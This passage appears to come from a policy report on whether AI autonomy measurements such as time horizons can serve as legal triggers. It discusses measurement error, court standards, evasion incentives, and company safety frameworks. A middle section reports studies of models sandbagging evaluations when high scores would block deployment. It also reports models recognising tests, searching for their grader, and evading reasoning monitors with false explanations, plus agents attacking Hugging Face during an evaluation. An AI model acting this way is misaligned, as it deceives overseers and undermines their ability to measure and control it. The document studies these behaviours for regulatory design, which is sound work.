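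A regulator could treat METR's intervals as probabilities about a system's true horizon, although strictly they aren't. If the regulator also assumed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, GPT-5 would have about a 38 percent chance of exceeding four hours and Opus 4.5 about 78 percent. If wrongly exempting a system were three times as bad as wrongly covering one, the law should cover any system with more than a 25 percent chance of exceeding four hours, which includes both.

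Whether a law should use the upper or lower bound of a model's measured autonomy depends on the duty. A short report to the government takes the developer little work, so it makes sense to require one when the upper bound reaches the legal threshold. Delaying a release is a much larger burden, but it may also prevent more harm, so a severe duty doesn't automatically call for the lower bound.

The upper-bound and lower-bound rules also give developers different incentives to improve the test. On METR's original suite, Opus 4.5's interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Time Horizon 1.1, which had twice as many long tasks, narrowed the interval to 170 to 729 minutes. With a 16-hour threshold and the upper-bound rule, Opus 4.5 would have been covered on the original suite but exempt on Time Horizon 1.1, so developers would have a reason to pay for more accurate tests. Under the lower-bound rule,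 developers would benefit from poor tests while the public bore the risk.

Courts make a similar choice when they set a standard of proof. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a psychiatric hospital, the US Supreme Court explained that the standard allocates the risk of error between the parties. The usual civil standard, more likely than not, is close to the point-estimate rule. A statute could set this standard and specify who must meet it, so that neither side could win just by pointing out that the interval is wide.

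### Retests, bands and presumptions

Testing a system again removes only some of the error. METR already makes six attempts at each task. More attempts would average out luck, but they wouldn't correct the human times or make the tasks more representative. Error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so narrowing an interval from a factor of two in each direction to a factor of 1.25 would take nearly ten times as many tasks ((ln 2 / ln 1.25)² ≈ 9.6). The number of tasks of eight hours or more would have to rise from 31 to about 300, and one person completing each of those once would need at least 2,400 hours.

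A law that allows retests must specify how to combine the results. Under British drink-driving law, police take two breath samples and use the lower reading. Suppose an AI system is exactly at the threshold and each test is equally likely to put it above or below. The law would cover the system 25 percent of the time if it used the lower of two results, and 75 percent of the time if it used the higher. Using the higher result fits the purpose of elicitation, which is to find the most a system can do, but each retest then increases the developer's risk of being covered.

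A law could also replace the threshold with a band, such as two to eight hours. Systems below the band would trigger no special duties, and systems above it would trigger all of them. Systems inside it, including GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, would require a report and a larger test. There would still be boundary disputes, since o3 would be inside by one minute. But a mistake at the lower edge would affect only whether the report and larger test were required, rather than the full set of duties.

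A law could also presume that a system is covered if its point estimate is above the threshold, and let the developer rebut this. EU law already does this with training compute. The developer is well placed to bring evidence, because it has the model, the test logs and usually the money for a bigger test. It should have to show that the horizon is probably below the threshold. If it only had to show that the measurement was noisy, Anthropic could exempt Opus 4.5 from a four-hour rule, since the interval starts below three hours. The regulator should likewise be able to show that a system with a low point estimate probably has a horizon above the threshold.

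Such disputes needn't take long. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so inexpensive duties could apply during a retest.

### Is a noisy threshold too vague?

European and American courts require laws to be reasonably clear, but not perfectly certain. In *Belgium v Commission* (2005), the EU's Court of Justice said that legal certainty requires clear and precise rules so that people can know their rights and obligations, but accepted that some uncertainty is inherent in legal rules. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipping organisations challenged a directive that penalised pollution caused by "serious negligence" without defining the term. The court upheld the directive partly because the member states' legal systems already used the concept, but the term "highly autonomous" has no comparable history in law.

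The US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma wage law in *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) because employers had to guess what "the current rate of per diem wages in the locality" meant. The Court explained in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that it tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation, partly because businesses can be expected to study the rules and ask the regulator what they mean.

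Under *United States v. Williams* (2008), a law is vague if it is unclear what fact must be proved, not merely because that fact is hard to prove. A rule that applies to systems with a four-hour time horizon on a named suite, with a specified harness and scoring method, identifies a definite fact, even if the measurement is noisy. A rule about "eight-hour tasks" may not, because it leaves open whose time is measured.

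Naming a suite also removes much of the statistical uncertainty, because the legal question is then how the system performed on those particular tasks, and nobody has to estimate how it would do on similar ones. This makes the rule more predictable, but it doesn't show that the tasks represent dangerous work or that four hours is a sensible threshold.

METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. This secrecy raises a separate problem, because unpublished rules may not be legally binding. In *Heinrich* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that an unpublished list of items banned from aircraft cabins couldn't impose obligations on individuals. *Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (2022) concerned the EU's limits on cigarette emissions, which rely on test methods from ISO, a private standards body. The court held that these methods bound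 companies with access to them, even though the EU had not published them in its Official Journal.

A regulator could therefore give developers the test method, the scoring rules and some practice tasks. A developer might still object that it couldn't examine the tasks its system was tested on. Letting an independent expert inspect them in confidence would be a reasonable compromise, but these cases don't settle whether it would be enough.

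### Would a court accept the agency's choice?

Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a US agency that set a threshold would have to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its decision. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Supreme Court said that courts should give agencies the most leeway on predictions at the frontiers of science. An agency could probably defend using an uncertain horizon estimate if it published the confidence interval and explained which mistakes it most wanted to avoid.

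An agency's leeway to rely on imperfect models has limits. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's classification of an industrial chemical as a high-risk pollutant because the agency had used a general model of how gases disperse, although the chemical was a solid at ordinary temperatures. An AI developer could make a similar argument if an agency used a time horizon measured on programming tasks to classify a system as a biological danger.

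Courts would defer less to an agency if the dispute were about what the statute meant. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a case in which Congress had told the Department of Energy to regulate "small" electric motors, and the department included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors between 1 and 3 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The dispute was over what "small" meant, not how to measure horsepower. The department won in 2011 because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024), so Congress should now expressly authorise the agency to define "autonomous" and to update the definition.

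Updates can be slow, however, because the usual US process of publishing a proposed rule and responding to comments takes several months to several years. By then, models may have outgrown the test suite. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers plan to revise or replace a threshold's metric as well as its value, but each change would give developers another decision to challenge.

### Can a private evaluator decide?

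The simplest autonomy law would cover any system whose time horizon, as measured by METR, exceeded a set threshold. It would also be the easiest to challenge in court, because a private organisation would in effect decide who had legal duties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. The comparison is imperfect because METR doesn't compete with AI developers, but a court would still want a public body to be in charge.

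The Federal Communications Commission collects money from telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet services, and a private company helps calculate the contributions. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld this scheme because the company only advised the commission, which made the decision. The Court also kept the existing rule that Congress may delegate power to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Under an autonomy law, METR could likewise run the tests while an agency approved the method, reviewed the result and remained free to reject it.

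EU law draws a similar distinction. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that the authority in charge of Europe's coal and steel market could not give broad discretion to the private bodies running a scrap-metal scheme, only clearly defined executive powers that were open to review. Running a fixed test is much closer to such a power than choosing the tasks or deciding whether an AI's ambiguous shortcut was cheating.

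A public body also cannot simply approve whatever its experts recommend. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university sought a customs exemption for an electron microscope, and the European Commission refused on the advice of a group of experts. The court annulled the decision. It found no sign that the experts had the necessary knowledge of the relevant sciences, and the university had been unable to put its case to them. An AI developer would likewise need a chance to challenge the tester's work.

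Current evaluation agreements are a poor basis for such a hearing. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Confidentiality had a larger effect on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A regulator, and any court reviewing its decision, would need to see that evidence before relying on those conclusions.

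### How car emissions law handles error

Measurement noise alone is a weak objection to an autonomy trigger, because the law already relies on imperfect measurements. The EU's Euro 6 rules limit a diesel car's nitrogen oxide emissions to 80 milligrams per kilometre. Laboratory tests predicted emissions on the road poorly, so the EU added a road test with portable equipment, which is less accurate than laboratory equipment. In 2016, the European Commission allowed cars to exceed the limit by 50 percent in this test to account for measurement error. It also set a temporary allowance of 110 percent to give manufacturers time to adapt. The Commission had to review the measurement allowance every year, and cut it to 43 percent in 2018 as the equipment improved.

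A similar allowance for autonomy would not be absurdly large. Opus 4.5's point estimate was 1.88 times its lower bound, so a regulator would need an estimate of about seven and a half hours to be sure that a system was above four. That 88 percent allowance is smaller than the temporary one for cars.

The Commission's allowances also led to a dispute over who could set them. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and the EU's General Court ruled in 2018 that the Commission had no power to relax a limit set by the legislature. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling in 2022 because the cities weren't entitled to bring the case. An autonomy law could avoid this dispute by specifying the size of the allowance or expressly letting the regulator set it.

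Working out how large the allowance should be would be harder. Engineers can compare a portable exhaust analyser's readings with those from more accurate laboratory equipment, but no such reference instrument exists for autonomy. If another benchmark gave a different result, it might be more accurate, or it might be measuring a different ability.

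## Could developers or models game an autonomy test?

Honest errors can raise or lower a system's measured time horizon, but a developer that wants to stay outside a law benefits only from errors that lower it. Besides chance, a result can be too low for four reasons. The developer may make little effort to find the system's best performance, or it may train the model to do badly on the test. The model may also underperform without anyone arranging it, or recognize the test and behave differently than it would with real users. Training a model to fail is fraud. Weak effort is hard to distinguish from a small budget, and a developer whose model underperforms on its own may be as misled as the regulator.

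### The incentive to score low

AI developers normally want high scores because high scores help sell the product. OpenAI published the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, but it might not have looked for them if a higher score had brought new legal duties. Existing safeguards mostly target inflated scores. Keeping test tasks private, as METR does, makes it harder for developers to train on them but doesn't stop developers or models from trying less hard.

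Firms in other industries have responded to thresholds in similar ways. Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates, from data on French firms between 1995 and 2007, that these laws burdened firms as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour would. They cost the economy an estimated 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

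Critics of the French laws cited, among other evidence, an unusually large number of firms with exactly 49 employees, which suggested that owners stopped hiring to avoid the rules. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) found that this peak appears in the headcounts employers declare to the tax authorities but not in headcounts calculated from workers' social security records. Many of the firms had apparently hired more people without declaring them. *Do firms under-report their workforce at 49 employees?* (IPP, 2022), a policy brief on the same finding, concludes that misreporting appears to cost firms little, which partly undermines the claim that the thresholds hold back growth.

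A regulator that saw several AI systems with time horizons just below eight hours would face the same question of whether the developers had held back the systems' abilities or only the results. It would need a second source of evidence to find out, as the French researchers did. It might not even recognize the cluster as deliberate, because three or four AI systems just below a threshold could easily be chance, whereas France has enough firms for a peak at 49 employees to stand out.

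In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in about 482,000 diesel cars to detect official emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test, so the cars passed, but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017, it pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

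Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and noticed that the Volkswagen cars polluted more there than in the laboratory. More laboratory tests would not have revealed this, since the cars would have passed those too. Once investigators knew about the difference, they could look for the software responsible. An AI model that has learned to recognize tests contains no separate piece of code for an investigator to find, and its developer may never have intended it to learn this.

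### Too little effort

A developer can under-elicit a model without making a false statement, by using a basic scaffold, allowing few attempts and reporting the result accurately. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR, which found that on some agent tasks, elicitation affected results much more than the model version did. A developer could therefore make its newest model look no more capable than an older one by testing it badly.

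Tests can underestimate a model's autonomy even when nobody is trying to game them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes most risk evaluations as biased towards underestimating the worst case. Researchers have reduced the bias by testing versions of a model that don't refuse harmful requests, giving models tools, and making small changes to their weights.

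A developer's promise to use such techniques is weak evidence that it used them well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 50 percent for justifying its elicitation methods. The company's framework mentioned prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools, but did not explain why the company's efforts would match those of someone trying to misuse the model.

### Deliberate underperformance

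Van der Weij and colleagues brought the term "sandbagging" into research on language models in 2024. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on AI deception, reports that the team told a model to answer questions wrongly if the correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it answered the same questions correctly under other instructions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* summarizes a 2025 experiment in which researchers told models to aim for particular scores on a multiple-choice exam. Models that were better at following instructions were also more susceptible to sandbagging.

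These results show that a developer could arrange a low score, but the models were following instructions. Other experiments gave the model a reason to fail without telling it to. In one described in *Lessons from a Chimp*, a model with the goal of advancing mathematics research learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes similar behaviour in several experiments where models learned that high scores would lead to restrictions.

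OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), written with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports how often models underperformed on a test of this kind. The released o3 model did so in 10.8 percent of samples, compared with 1.7 percent for a version from before its safety training. Over an earlier stage of training, the model's reasoning about evaluation increased when a high score would block its deployment, but not when a low score would.

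An autonomy trigger would create the same incentive in real life. The experimenters stated the consequence in the test itself, but under a real law, a model would have to learn about the statute from its training data and connect it to the task. Nobody knows how often that would happen, but publishing the law would make it possible.

### How well can testers detect it?

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, unless a secret trigger was present. The other three were not trained to sandbag but had odd habits, such as switching languages, that might arouse suspicion. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, changing prompts and examining the models' internal activity.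 They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged the remaining three models.

The testers then got another 80 person-hours and were allowed to train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the testers still struggled to tell the honest models from the sandbaggers.

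Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate. One team had also trained the sandbaggers specifically to fool the other, so the game resembles developer fraud more closely than accidental underperformance. A model that reasons about its strategy in writing might be easier to catch. But *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites an experiment in which a monitor read leading models' reasoning, and the models still evaded detection 16 to 36 percent of the time by inventing false explanations for their wrong answers.

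Detectors that read a model's internal activity haven't solved the problem either. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), they vary from model to model and generalize poorly from one type of deception to another.

For an autonomy trigger, restoring a model's performance matters more than finding out why it was low. If a system completes eight-hour tasks after a little training, it has the ability the law addresses, whether or not it was hiding that ability. False accusations of hiding ability, which ruined the testers' score in the game, would then do less harm.

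But the method has practical limits. Training on tasks from a different test did not restore the sandbaggers' performance, so a regulator would need correct solutions to its own tasks. In the game, a stronger model supplied the solutions. If the system under test is the best in the world, no stronger model exists, and skilled people would have to record themselves doing the eight-hour tasks. Taylor and colleagues also used questions with clear answers, and it's uncertain whether one example would work as well for a long, open-ended job.

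### Models that recognize the test

Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that an experimental model mentioned being tested much more often late in a training run focused on capabilities than early in it. The rate rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent of samples from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, although the training included no such tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo researcher Hobbhahn (2025) adds that the late version regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it. He also asks how far anyone can trust the other 80 percent of samples, since a model might recognize a test without mentioning it.

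OpenAI reported in 2026 that the same figure stayed at zero on capability tests throughout the run. This is reassuring for an autonomy trigger, which depends on capability tests, but a broader measure that included any reasoning about grading or oversight rose on both kinds of test. Models may also recognize capability tests without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of recognition in about 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and under 1 percent of real conversations with Claude.

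In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use when asked. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which was which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, where guessing would give 50 percent. Scores ranged from 76 to 89 percent, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones. Li and colleagues asked directly, so the results show what models can recognize when prompted. A model might never raise the question by itself.

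Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which mentioning the test had little effect on open-weight models' behaviour, and another in which it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. It also cites a finding that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. If so, time horizons are less exposed to this problem than self-replication tests, because an instruction to copy yourself to another server looks much more like a safety test than a request to fix a program does.

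*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test. An autonomy law should specify whether it covers a system in that situation. If the law applied only after a valid test, the models best at recognizing tests would escape regulation. Covering the system until a valid test is completed would be safer, though the developer would need a way to challenge the evaluator's decision.

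Requiring models to score below some limit for test recognition would be less useful. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared 37 models and found that evaluation awareness covers at least three traits that are only weakly related, so a model could score well on one and badly on another.

### Is a compute threshold harder to evade?

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing one to teach another, enlarging one, and using more compute at run time. It estimates that reuse, which includes distillation, can cut the training compute needed by up to a factor of ten. A company could keep the large model secret and sell only the distilled one.

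Enlarging a model means adding untrained parts to a finished one and training the result. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20 to 76 percent less compute, so a model equivalent to one trained with 10^26 operations might need only 2.4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25. They propose lowering the threshold for models made in these ways and counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. The regulator would then have to know how each model was made, which is harder to check than total compute.

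Unlike training less, these techniques let a developer avoid the law without making the model less capable, so they don't reduce the danger. The table compares them with ways to stay below an autonomy threshold.

| Way to stay below the threshold | Trigger avoided | Does the danger fall? | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train less | Compute | Usually | Chip and cloud records |
| Reuse or enlarge an existing model | Compute | Little or not at all | The model's training history |
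| Use more computation at run time | Compute | No | A test of the whole system |
| Remove the ability | Autonomy | Yes, if it is really gone | Outside testers who can train the model |
| Test with little effort | Autonomy | No | An independent test |
| Train the model to score low | Autonomy | No | Training on the test's own tasks |

A legislature should want developers to respond by removing the ability, but even an honest attempt can go wrong. Taylor and colleagues point out that shallow methods of removing dangerous knowledge may only hide it, accidentally producing a sandbagging model.

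An autonomy trigger is probably easier to evade than a compute threshold, because testing a model badly takes less work than redesigning its training or falsifying chip records. But a model trained just below a compute threshold stays below it, while a low autonomy score lasts only until someone gets a higher one. Once a model is on sale, any customer who builds a better scaffold might do that. A developer that keeps the model for internal use is much less likely to be caught.

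### What would make cheating harder?

Outside testers, whom some US bills would license, need more access than ordinary customers have. The auditing game suggests that they should be able to train the model, not just read its answers. They should also get a version that doesn't refuse tasks, since a model gets the same low score whether it refuses a task or can't do it.

A law could set a minimum standard for elicitation, with a stated number of attempts, a computing budget and a period of fine-tuning. Developers would then have a reason to do no more than the minimum. A better rule would also require them to test the system with the best scaffold they use in their own products or give their own staff, and to report any higher score they already know about. This would add little work, because they would have built the scaffold anyway.

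Penalties for misreporting have to account for the chance of getting caught. If a company gains $200 million by avoiding a delayed release and has a one in five chance of being caught, the fine must exceed $1 billion to make cheating unprofitable. Proving that a developer trained a model to fail may be very difficult, given how badly the testers did in the game. Proving that the developer left test runs out of its report or deleted the logs would be easier, so the law should make those separate offences.

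The regulator could also compare the test report with the company's advertising. Suppose a company tells customers that its agent can do a full day's work alone, but reports a time horizon of two hours. Either claim might be false, and although companies do exaggerate in advertising, the difference could justify a second test at the company's expense. A company might respond by advertising less boldly, but it would lose sales.

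Records of real use are the closest equivalent to road-testing a car. Models seem to reason about grading and oversight much less in real use than in tests. OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01 percent of a sample of internal programming conversations and 0.03 percent of a sample of ChatGPT responses, compared with more than half of samples in its sandbagging test of o3. A regulator could ask for the success rate on completed jobs of different lengths. However, users mostly give agents work they expect them to manage, and the logs may contain private information. The records also come too late for duties that apply before release, unless the developer has already used the model internally and the law requires it to keep the logs.

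## What happened when companies wrote autonomy thresholds into their own safety frameworks?

AI companies have used a voluntary version of the autonomy trigger since September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a stated level of ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted similar frameworks. The companies wrote the thresholds, judged their own models against them and could amend the text whenever they liked.

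### From self-replication to AI research

Under its first policy, Anthropic looked for early signs that a model could replicate by itself, and its benchmark for autonomy was tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In a review a year later, Anthropic admitted that it had replaced the test tasks named in the policy without amending the policy, although the wording arguably required an amendment. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several attempts, out of others. Anthropic considered the added risk minimal. Models soon exceeded the benchmark, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was well over eight hours.

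In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress.

OpenAI made a similar change a month later. Fortune (2025) describes the company's Preparedness Framework as covering the risk that models will improve themselves and escape human control. The April 2025 revision separated those two dangers. Self-improvement remained a "tracked" category, with thresholds and safeguards. The Decoder reports that autonomous replication became a "research" category, for risks that OpenAI doesn't yet understand or can't test well.

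Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, had an autonomy threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself. The company dropped that threshold in February 2025. It kept thresholds for accelerating or automating AI research and added others for models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic says it focuses on AI research because AI systems are probably strong in this field, their ability is easier to assess there than in others, and faster AI research could bring on every other danger sooner. Focusing on AI research also changed what the companies were measuring. A tester can give one system a server and see whether it copies itself, but the pace of AI progress depends on a company's staff, chips and whole family of models. A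 threshold based on that pace is therefore closer to the company-level regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose than to a test of one system.

### What the frameworks require now

The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with OpenAI's framework as revised in 2025.

| | Anthropic: AI research | Anthropic: misalignment | OpenAI: self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Replacing all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Plausibly able to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | "High": like giving every researcher a skilled mid-career assistant. "Critical": fully automated AI research |
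| Test | Trends in model capability, plus judgment about the cause | Evidence about abilities, behaviour and access | Mostly OpenAI's own evaluations |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| What follows | Security research, records of all critical AI development, alignment tests and published reports | Published reports on abilities, monitoring and risk | "High": security controls. "Critical": safeguards not yet specified |

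Anthropic's misalignment threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for acting alone and deceiving people. It therefore combines autonomous capability with granted autonomy. A company could bring a system below the threshold by withdrawing its access, without changing the model. That makes sense for a risk of sabotage, but lawmakers would also have to specify how soon the duties resume after access is restored.

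OpenAI's "Critical" level requires either an AI research scientist better than any human or a pace of development, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A company that had doubled its pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but be far from OpenAI's. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 revision, points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond at the Critical level.

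The omission became more pressing in August 2026, though because of hacking rather than self-improvement. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model, and classed it as Critical the next month. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training, citing both Astra and an incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident took place during an evaluation, so safeguards that begin at release would have come too late.

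### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to holding back models that lacked the required safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

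Under the industry list, for example, developers should show that even a malicious employee with full access couldn't use a model to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to the chief executive too. Anthropic itself plans to keep comprehensive logs and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the tests couldn't establish whether the models had passed them, so the results did little to persuade other companies or governments. Federal action on safety had been slow. The strongest security measures Anthropic might need could be impossible without government help. And if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

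The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on Anthropic's old promises when making important decisions, and that breaking them makes future agreements between AI companies and governments harder. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. In a second post, he calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the change at Anthropic, thinks specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

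Fortune reports that in 2025 OpenAI was already willing to consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had released a similar one, although it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

Competition is a good reason to doubt voluntary thresholds, but it is a weak argument against a law, which would bind rivals too. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate. Its complaint that the tests are ambiguous is harder for a legislature to address, because a statute wouldn't make them clearer.

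### What counts as doubling?

Anthropic's doubling threshold requires two years' progress in one, measured against both the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and continued progress must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

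In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that rate would fit two normal years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. This threshold is demanding if AI speeds up only the research. If compute still grew threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in the year (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3³). Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress would give a combined gain of only 3 × 9 = 27, or 1.5 times the normal rate overall.

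In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. That figure describes who does the work, while Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast the models improve, which helps explain why the two can give different impressions.

If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). To double the speed, the other 74 percent would also have to go about 1.5 times as fast, which is possible if Claude assists with work that people lead. But even doubling researchers' output may not double progress, because experiments also need chips. Claude's share of the work could also rise with little effect on progress if it took over routine jobs that weren't causing delays.

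Staff estimates of their own productivity are even further from the rate of progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. People may overestimate their own gains, but both numbers could be roughly right, since they measure different things.

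### From "not yet" to "met"

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that it hadn't reached the doubling threshold, though SiliconANGLE notes that the company was less confident of this than before. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, although the company considered a factor above two plausible.

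METR saw the private version and calculated that one indicator in it implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

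According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and did not designate the model as exceeding the threshold. In November, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic would have met the threshold under a rule based on the upper bound, but not under one based on the point estimate or the lower bound. Its policy has no rule for which figure to use. Based on her own reading of the policy, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

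The estimate also depends on which models count. According to thezvi, it was about 1.7 in an earlier system card and rose to 1.9 when unreleased models were added. Outsiders who could test only Anthropic's public products would therefore have seen less acceleration, which is a good reason for such a law to cover internal models.

Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met its autonomy threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold.

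The two statements are consistent, because the policy lets Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling. But Anthropic must have an outside reviewer examine a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the AI research threshold. It's unclear whether this duty applies yet if the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has crossed it. METR's review shows that Anthropic was willing to invite outsiders anyway, but a regulator would still need to know whether it could require an outside review.

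Development continued after Anthropic declared the threshold met. One related safeguard was already in place. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters, ahead of its January 2027 target. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the other implications of meeting the threshold. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. It also relays criticism from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, of the race towards AI that can build itself. Anthropic's chief executive has moved towards asking for legal limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully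 taking over its own improvement.

### Moving thresholds and failing tests

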